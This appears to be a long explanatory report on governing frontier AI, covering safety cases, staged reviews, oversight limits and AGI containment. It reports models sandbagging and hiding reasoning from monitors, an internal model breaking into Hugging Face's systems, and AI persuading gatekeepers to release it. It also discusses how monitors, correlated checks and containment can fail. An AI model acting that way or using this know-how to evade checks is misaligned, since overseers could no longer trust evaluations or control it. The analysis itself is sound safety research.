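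The November verdict is harder to check than the one on Astra. A working exploit in a test browser directly proves a cyber ability, but nobody can safely or lawfully run the equivalent experiment for a new pandemic weapon. Testers have to check parts of the task, such as designing an agent or planning its production, and infer whether a model could do all of it. The threshold also refers to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which few testers can assemble for each release. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 to match the threat more closely, but testers still cannot run the full experiment.

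### Safety cases and staged reviews

A test score alone cannot settle such questions, so developers have begun to move towards safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe these as defensible, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for Astra might argue that criminals cannot use it for serious attacks because it refuses their requests, classifiers catch most of what gets through, and investigators ban repeat offenders. Each step needs evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest one.

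In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Anthropic has similarly stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls, which it found "overly rigid", and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make.

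OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds a review when a model moves from research to staff use and another when it moves from staff use to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the stages in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. The model must pass tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before staff can use it in ordinary work. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work. OpenAI adds more safety tests at release, and outside testing for the most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

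The review before staff use is especially valuable because a model used by staff can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. A mistake can therefore do serious harm before any customer has seen the model. But every stage depends on evidence about how the model behaves, and models may be getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Models that suspect a test

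Anthropic warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Researchers call the ability to detect testing "evaluation awareness". It matters most for tests of alignment, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

Good behaviour in a test may show only how a model acts when it detects that it is being checked. Tests of ability have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Most of these tests instructed the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. But a company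 that relies on a model falling below a capability threshold needs to know that the model did not sandbag.

Developers have partial answers. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, since a model may find it harder to recognise a test built from real work. OpenAI's monitors flagged about half as many serious problems as with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) also recommends monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's policy goes further for models that can automate research, recommending that the company consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence, since they may be producing the analysis as well as undergoing the tests.

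### Powerful models inside the company

The early frameworks focused on release. But a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, with more access and fewer restrictions than any customer would have. The July intrusion at Hugging Face came from this kind of use. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI used for research and did not plan to release. It was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical. So a model can cause serious trouble during internal use without reaching the Critical threshold.

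OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and internal use involving tools. The company has since widened the coverage, which takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored. Anthropic requires itself to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Anthropic makes this judgement itself, and the model can be in use before the analysis is published.

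The law only partly covers companies' internal use of their models. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. The EU's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

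Outsiders therefore know little about a company's strongest models before release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. The policy requires outside review of these reports only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold or the Trust asks for a review, although Anthropic aims to make such reviews normal practice. The company must show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

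On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models. It could also widen the gap between the models the company has and those outsiders can examine, unless outsiders are given access. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to that of employees.

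### Companies can rewrite their own thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes fixed problems, such as a three-month testing schedule that the company found pushed its teams to test often rather than well. Others weakened the requirements. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help would prompt more testing, instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before it first put its ASL-3 security standard into effect, it removed the requirement that the standard stop sophisticated insiders. The 2026 rewrite dropped the company's commitment to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did.

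OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it judged that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again.

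Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes every version with a list of differences. That makes it difficult to change the policy unnoticed, but the people who approve a change still run the company that benefits from it. On Astra, the Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure but objects more broadly that OpenAI created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold and did the assessment itself. Outsiders can't tell whether another company's top level means the same thing.

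### How far safeguards have tightened

Defenders of the frameworks answer that companies should revise them, because the safeguards are meant to tighten as models become more capable. Companies writing rules in 2023 could not have anticipated the models of 2026, and strict safeguards on weak models would have cost a lot and protected few people.

The record supports this best for misuse by outsiders. OpenAI strengthened its cyber protections with each launch after February 2026, when it first treated a deployed model as having High cyber capability. Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

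The record is weaker for dangers inside the company. OpenAI made its largest changes to monitoring and isolation after its models had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic has strengthened outside review by letting the Trust demand it, but its promise to stop has become more conditional. The company writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced", referring to models that can automate research. It plans a separate policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

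Both companies now want stronger laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability (Lehane, 2026). Amodei proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Such a law could hold a company to its thresholds when keeping them became expensive, and could stop it from using rivals' lack of limits as an excuse. The regulator would still need people who could tell a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one, even when an AI system had written much of it.

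## What happens to oversight when the system outperforms its overseers

A regulator who reads a safety case has to judge whether its argument is sound. Courts, auditors and legislatures need the same ability, because they cannot correct a decision they cannot assess. This ability depends on what *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) calls "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Political theorists have seldom stated this condition because it has always held. Officials and citizens differ widely in expertise, but they are all human, and one person can usually follow another's reasons with enough time and help.

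Two sides can be comparable without being equally able. Rost calls a gap in ability "bounded" while overseers can still evaluate the other side independently, and "radical" once they can no longer do so well enough for the usual checks to work. Oversight therefore fails under a radical gap by definition, which proves nothing about AI. The definition leaves open where the gap becomes radical for a given task, and whether checks fail one at a time or all at once as a system approaches that point.

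### Opacity, incomprehensibility and volume

Rost distinguishes opacity, where people could understand the reasoning but cannot see it, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow it. COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque but not incomprehensible. Its developer treated the method as a trade secret, yet in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it, with written warnings. Disclosure would have solved the problem, because anyone with statistical training could then have assessed the tool. Neural networks are opaque for a different reason, and interpretability research, which studies their internal workings, may solve part of that problem.

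No such tool would help if a system's plan depended on weighing ten thousand interacting considerations at once. Rost expects this to be normal for superintelligence, because its advantage would come from mental operations that people cannot perform. That may go too far, because mathematicians regularly follow proofs they could never have found. A system can likewise be far better than people at finding answers and still explain many of them. Rost accepts that if the obstacle turns out to be opacity, a failure that seems to need new political theory becomes an engineering problem.

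Reviewers can also lose track of work they would understand if they had time to read it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They studied public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

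About 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use received a formal review, the same share as before, but reviewers wrote much less about each line. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them. Frontier developers may also review their private code differently.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without using AI. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company must hold back every release that depends on that work until someone can. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No frontier developer has tried the scheme. It does not require staff to explain why a model behaves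 as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that. The audits could reveal that people no longer understand their own work, but would not help them understand reasoning that is beyond them.

### Six existing arrangements compared

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looked for signs of strain in six arrangements that already exist. He asked the same six questions about each and answered them from official documents and published research on a four-point scale: strong, adequate, strained or failing. The questions cover:

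- legitimacy: whether the people bound by decisions get reasons they could reasonably accept
- accountability: whether an independent body can obtain information, demand a justification and impose consequences
- corrigibility: whether outsiders have the power to correct, limit or halt the AI system
- non-domination: whether affected people can effectively challenge decisions
- subsidiarity: whether authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well
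- resilience: whether the arrangement can survive the failure of one of its parts

The table is ordered from left to right, roughly from the smallest capability gap to the largest. The exception is nuclear inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Rost included only because people often propose it as a model for AI. The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Dimension | Sentencing tools in US courts | FDA rules for medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA nuclear inspection | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
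|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
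| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The voluntary commitments fail on four dimensions. Developers choose which risks to address, run the tests and interpret the results. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification. Rost rates corrigibility as strained rather than failing because developers sometimes delay or restrict their own models.

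The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes some of its findings, which earns it a better rating for accountability. It fails on corrigibility because it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, change it or hold it back. The FDA has that power over medical devices and can order recalls. It can also approve a plan for how an AI device may change after it goes on sale, and any change outside the plan requires a new review. Rost suggests a similar rule for frontier models, although a model that could game the limits would weaken it.

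Rost finds that five of the six arrangements are strained or failing on non-domination and four on legitimacy, compared with three each on corrigibility and resilience. He attributes the difference to what each dimension requires. People must understand a decision before they can accept its reasons or challenge it, but a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the system works. The explanation is sensible, but a difference of one or two cases is weak evidence for it.

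He also argues that disclosure stops working once the party being examined can adapt to it, for example when a model recognises a test and behaves differently. If so, a very capable but passive program that predicts protein structures should remain easy to govern through disclosure, while a weaker system that responds strategically might not. This prediction is testable, but his sample contains no case that tests it.

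Rost did all the ratings himself and marks three of them as borderline. A bigger problem is that the weakest institutions oversee the strongest models in the sample. Leaving out the IAEA, the counts of strained or failing ratings are 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 from left to right. Without the voluntary commitments, only the step from the EU AI Act to the UK institute suggests that strain grows with capability at the top of the range. Rost acknowledges that ordering the cases by institutional maturity would fit about as well. The FDA does best although it oversees more sophisticated systems than the courts do. The comparison therefore gives good reason to think that legal powers matter, but little information about the effect of capability alone.

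Rost also answers the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a system more intelligent than people. He replies that his standards are not rigged, since existing institutions' ratings vary, passing on some standards and failing on others. That shows that human institutions can meet the standards, but not that the standards are right for judging a superhuman system. Someone who cared only about results could still reject them.

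Some of the April 2026 ratings already need revision. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to fine the providers of the most capable models on the EU market, so a rating of "failing" for their accountability there is now probably too harsh. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has committed to embedded evaluators. The UK still has no law that lets its institute block a release, so the corrigibility rating there stands.

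### Why separate checks can fail together

Developers and regulators often respond to doubts about one safeguard by adding more, a strategy called defence in depth. Its value depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, the same rate as a single technique.

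Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. For its own risk assessments the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a simple "beta factor model" that splits a component's failures into those that happen independently and those whose cause disables the whole group. The same idea applies to three checks on an AI system. Let *p* be the chance that any one check misses a dangerous action, and *b* the fraction of those misses that come from a shared cause. The chance that all three miss it is then:

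*P* = *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)<sup>3</sup>

The term *bp* covers cases where a shared cause defeats all three checks at once, and the rest of the formula covers separate misses that happen to coincide. If each check misses 10% of dangerous actions and no misses share a cause, 0.1% of those actions get past all three. If 20% of the misses have a shared cause, about 2% get through, roughly twenty times as many. Using ten checks instead of three would still let about 2% through, because extra checks reduce only the coincidental misses. Cutting the shared fraction from 20% to 10% would nearly halve the share that gets through.

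The 20% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the shared fraction for the checks on a frontier model. The formula also ignores causes that defeat two checks but not the third. The NRC notes that nuclear plants have generally replaced the beta factor model with more detailed ones, but still considers it useful when data on shared causes are scarce.

There is reason to think the shared fraction grows with the capability gap. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, yet legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else when the term ends. Rost points out that these checks work separately only because legislators can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If overseers cannot judge an AI system's work, they learn little from its disclosures, cannot assess its answers to their questions, and will not know when to switch it off, even if they still can.

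Checks that use AI can also share causes of failure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture. An obvious remedy is to have one company's model check another's.

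Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested that remedy on 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, from five families. They gave pairs of models the same claims and counted how often both accepted the same false one. In their main comparison they read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. If two checkers have error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate of joint misses is:

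*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) × √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false claims. With another type, joint misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy matters more. Under the formula, if two checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates instead would cut them to 2.0%. A company choosing an AI checker should therefore consider its accuracy before considering who made it.

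Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. For example, a model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong once. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to establish a minimum rate of shared error. The method misses cases where two models make the same mistake consistently, which more reliable models are more likely to do.

The problem extends to the methods developers use to make models safe. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals. Three of the techniques that are easiest to adopt, including training on human feedback, are vulnerable to the same five conditions. They reached these judgments by argument rather than experiment and call them exploratory. They conclude that researchers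 should often prefer a technique whose weaknesses differ from those of the others, even if it fails more often.

### AI systems as overseers

People need not oversee advanced AI unaided. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help weaker overseers supervise stronger systems, often by having AI models check one another. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this works as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a model that is working against it:

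- In Mafia, villagers try to identify the killer hidden among them.
- In Debate, a judge picks a winner after two models argue opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

The researchers measured each model's skill in each role and compared it with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They then calculated the chance that a chain of overseers would succeed, with each model supervising a somewhat stronger one, and chose the number of links that maximized it. The table shows their estimates for a gap of 400 rating points, at which the stronger model would win about ten out of eleven votes.

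| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the rates for the other three games but barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In all four games, the estimates generally fall as the gap widens. The exact figures would not carry over to a real laboratory, because the games are simple and the models date from 2025 or earlier and worked against the overseer only because they were instructed to. The results do show that adding intermediate overseers does not guarantee success, even when the number of them is optimal.

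*ReplayRCA* (2026) has more encouraging results for ordinary failures. Five AI supervisors watched agents and could intervene when a run seemed to be going wrong. Over 87 runs, the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, prevented 29.1 points of damage on the benchmark's scale, after subtracting points for interruptions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, did about as well with 27.5 points. Most supervisors rarely raised false alarms, although GPT-6 Luna raised them in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway.

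A company could therefore use a small, cheap model to catch many of its agents' mistakes. But every failing run came from the three weakest of the four worker models tested, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a system much stronger than its supervisor, and even less about supervising one that is trying to avoid detection.

Companies may also fail to use the oversight available to them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow the gap by helping people understand experiments, or widen it by producing more experiments that need checking. Even a company with excellent tools might skip the checks to save time or money. Developers already use AI monitors, as OpenAI did with Astra, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier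 developer using a scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in production.

AI assistance thus handles the problem of volume well. It also works against unintentional mistakes if the checker is accurate at the particular task. It is much weaker against a system that can mislead its human overseers and their AI assistants in the same way.

### Checking results without following the reasoning

Legislatures have long overseen central banks whose economic expertise they cannot match. They give the bank a narrow task, such as keeping inflation near a target, and anyone can check the result. Legislators also have their own economists, who can tell them whether the bank's excuses are plausible. A company can do the same with an AI system by giving it a narrow job whose results people can measure.

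The arrangement also relies on a large community of economists outside the bank who criticise its decisions and disagree with one another in public. Rost draws on the philosophers John Hardwig and Alvin Goldman to argue that laypeople can sensibly trust experts because other experts can challenge them. If a system has no human peers, laypeople lose that reason to trust it. Models from rival companies could provide some of the missing criticism, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, they would be a weaker check than the same number of independent critics.

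Machine-checked proofs are the strongest example of trusting results without following the reasoning. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so nobody needs to know how an AI system found the proof. The checker remains just as reliable when the prover becomes more intelligent. This reply to Rost holds completely wherever people can state exactly what they want to prove.

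In most work, overseers cannot rely on formal proof alone. Engineers might prove that a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent can never exceed its spending cap, but the proof would not show that the agent bought the right goods or treated suppliers fairly. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what the engineers intended. If it leaves out purchases that helpers make on the agent's behalf, the agent could still overspend through them even though the proof is correct.

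Where proof is impossible, overseers can judge a system by its record. Rost identifies two obstacles to this for very capable systems. First, overseers need to know what would have happened without the system, which is difficult if it has changed the circumstances. Second, a system that understands its evaluation better than they do can influence the measures they use. For example, if a developer judges an AI research system by benchmark scores, the system might learn to produce models that do well on benchmarks and little else.

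A track record is also better evidence about small, frequent errors than about rare disasters. After a thousand good orders for cardboard, the manufacturer can be fairly confident about the next one, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the agent would misuse access to the company's whole network. Finding that out by trial and error would be too dangerous.

### How fast different tools may weaken

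If oversight weakens when people can no longer judge a system's work, the governance tools that depend most on human judgement should weaken first. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how different tools weaken as AI improves. The mechanisms are plausible, but they differ from tool to tool.

Liability requires a court to connect a harm to someone responsible for it. When an agent splits a task among twenty helpers, its owner, its vendor and the developer of the model can each blame the others. Legislators could make the owner liable even if it was not careless, and good logs would help a court establish what happened. If the law adapted, liability might weaken slowly, but it still would not help much with harms too large for any company to pay for.

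As systems surpass their overseers, some audits will probably stay useful longer than others. Tests of a model's behaviour may weaken quickly, because a general system can do far more things than testers can try, and it may recognise the tests. Audits of people and equipment should last longer, because an auditor doesn't need to understand the model's reasoning to ask engineers to explain their work or to time how long an agent's helpers keep running after a stop order.

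Self-regulation may work well at first because developers know their systems better than anyone else. But competition could weaken it even before developers stop understanding their systems. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, made some commitments depend on what rivals do. More capable models could increase competitive pressure by making it more valuable to be ahead.

Controls on computing power depend the least on judging a system, since inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation a training run uses. They are also the only one of these tools for which we have an estimate of how quickly they will weaken. Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer three years from now could match today's systems with one twenty-seventh of the computation. This is fast, but predictable enough for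 a legislature to schedule lower thresholds in advance. Each reduction would bring more companies under the rules, including many with harmless systems.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to apply the same tool to increasingly strong models while keeping the institution and its legal powers the same. Until they do, it is safer to assume that any control that depends on someone recognising a bad decision will become less reliable as systems improve.

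## What containing an AGI would require

Containment limits what an AI system can do even when no one can follow its reasoning, so it is attractive when a system outperforms its overseers. But the barriers may have flaws that a capable system can find, and people still need to get useful work out of the contained system.

### From sealed boxes to working agents

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined one of the simplest designs, an "oracle" that acts in the world only by answering questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, because people act on the answers. It might persuade its operators to give it more freedom, or recommend a plan with consequences they did not foresee.

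In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how researchers could safely test an AGI whose abilities and motives they did not know. They imagined an AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Such a system would treat bugs in the game no differently from jumping, so it would use any bug that raised its score. If a bug gave it access to the computer running the game, it might keep looking for a higher score there. They also predicted that many systems aware of being tested would try to pass, and to take control of the test environment if they could.

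Their paper lists six things a container should do:

- block any input or output channel that the developers did not intend
- keep the system from altering logs and debugging information
- run checks that shut the system down if it misbehaves, and that it cannot remove or inspect in detail
- let researchers repeat a test exactly
- return the hardware to a clean state after each test
- stop simultaneous tests from communicating with one another

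No software available in 2016 did all six. Air-gapping, which means disconnecting a computer from every network, reduces the number of channels but does not protect the logs. Babcock and colleagues therefore proposed several layers of barriers, with alarms in the outer ones, so that developers could shut a system down after it broke through the first.

They also sorted containment measures by how burdensome they are. "Light" measures are about as much trouble as adopting a new software library, "medium" ones noticeably reduce performance or slow development, and "heavy" ones severely limit what the AI can be used for. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for systems that could improve themselves.

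Developers have since moved away from oracles. An agent that reads email, writes software and searches the web is useful because it can act. So companies now usually start with a working agent and decide how much access to take away, and each restriction removes some of what customers are paying for.

### Networks, tools and model weights

The most basic restriction is a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, tools and connections a system can use. Without the live internet, a model learning to program cannot look up current documentation or download new software packages. Engineers have to prepare copies, which go out of date, and the model may handle real websites less well after release. Strict limits also tempt staff to get around them. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create unintended connections to solve a technical problem.

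Developers also have to protect the model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
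| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Higher security levels require developers to give fewer people access, use more specialised hardware and isolate their systems more strictly, all of which slow research. These levels are designed to stop human thieves. A model that tried to copy itself would already be running on machines that have to read its weights, so good defences against foreign spies might not stop it.

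A cap on outgoing data protects against both kinds of theft. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending out all the weights would take about 116 days. But if each user receives 50 words a second, at six bytes per word, the same connection can serve only about 330 people at once. A service for 3.3 million simultaneous users would need 10,000 times the capacity, enough to send out the weights in about 17 minutes. A simple cap therefore suits an internal research model much better than a popular product, whose developer would also have to check what kind of data was being sent.

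### A stop mechanism and independent monitoring

A stop mechanism should work without the system's cooperation. If the stop command is another instruction that an agent reads, the agent might ignore it, or delete it because it interferes with a task. Engineers can avoid this by building the mechanism into the infrastructure that runs the model, where the agent has no access. The system should also stop by default if the mechanism fails.

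The main cost comes from false alarms. If a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, every hour of unnecessary delay wastes $200,000. Stopping a system that a hospital or power grid relies on could cost much more, and people might hesitate to do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists this kind of reliance among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, along with systems that run in many places at once and the difficulty of detecting that something has gone wrong.

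Detection requires monitoring that neither the AI system nor the team hoping for a good result can influence. This monitoring takes a lot of computing power, and outside monitors also need access to a company's secrets. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI was unusually open, but the investigation happened at its invitation and weeks after the break-in.

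METR wants future investigators to have much more access. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Each new point of access is another place from which someone could steal a model. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, lists secure infrastructure for outside testing, including protection against model theft, among the problems that still need work.

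### Limits on how people use the output

Restricting what people may do with a system's answers is probably the requirement that most reduces its usefulness. Babcock and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to let an AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Ten questions with four options each allow about a million possible sets of answers, which leaves very little room for persuasion or hidden instructions, but also too little for a software program or a treatment plan. A single answer can still do great harm if the question is whether to launch a missile.

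A system that can converse freely with its operators might persuade them to release it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI, and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result. A few role-playing games are weak evidence of how often real operators would give in, but they show that a person who intends to keep an AI confined can be persuaded to release it.

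Advice can also have large effects without any manipulation. Suppose the three thousand companies that bought up a city's water-treatment chemical had used a contained system that could only make recommendations. If their human buyers had followed its advice, the water utility would still have run out of the chemical. Containment would have worked at every company, but it would have covered only the system's direct actions.

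AI research raises the same problem with higher stakes. A model with no internet access can still write code that engineers use to train its successor or to build the next container. If the engineers don't understand the code, the model affects systems far outside its sandbox. They could check every line independently, but then they would lose much of the speed that made the model worth using.

### Why no program can detect every harmful program

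*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) argues that perfect containment is impossible in principle. Its argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program would finish or run forever. Suppose one could, and call it Halt. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if Halt predicts that the program would finish and stopping if Halt predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary receives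 its own text, Halt's prediction is therefore wrong either way, so Halt cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that no program can detect harm in every case either:

1. Suppose a program called Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running any program *R* on any input *D* would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something that harms humans.
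3. Because *T* is isolated, it cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when *T* finishes.
4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would then reveal whether *T* finishes: Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true if and only if *T* halts on *I*.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a system can run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and can take at least one harmful action. They call a machine "containable" if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to determine correctly in every case whether harm would result, so they conclude that nobody can compute one.

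### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is correct, but the definition of "containable" is demanding. A container that blocked every action would keep everyone safe but fail the definition, because it would also block harmless actions. A practical checker can classify programs as safe, unsafe or unknown. If operators refuse to run the unknown programs, they lose some harmless ones but never have to solve the halting problem.

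Engineers can also restrict the kind of program they accept. For example, a program is certain to finish if every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and the program cannot restart itself. Engineers can often prove more about programs like this using formal verification. The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, but a reliable procedure can still exist for a limited class.

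Physical limits also help. The theorem allows a program unlimited time and memory, but operators can cut the power after an hour, so they need to know only what the system might do within that hour. They can also check whether its computer has a network cable without analysing the program. Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, but not to how engineers wrote the program or what they connected it to.

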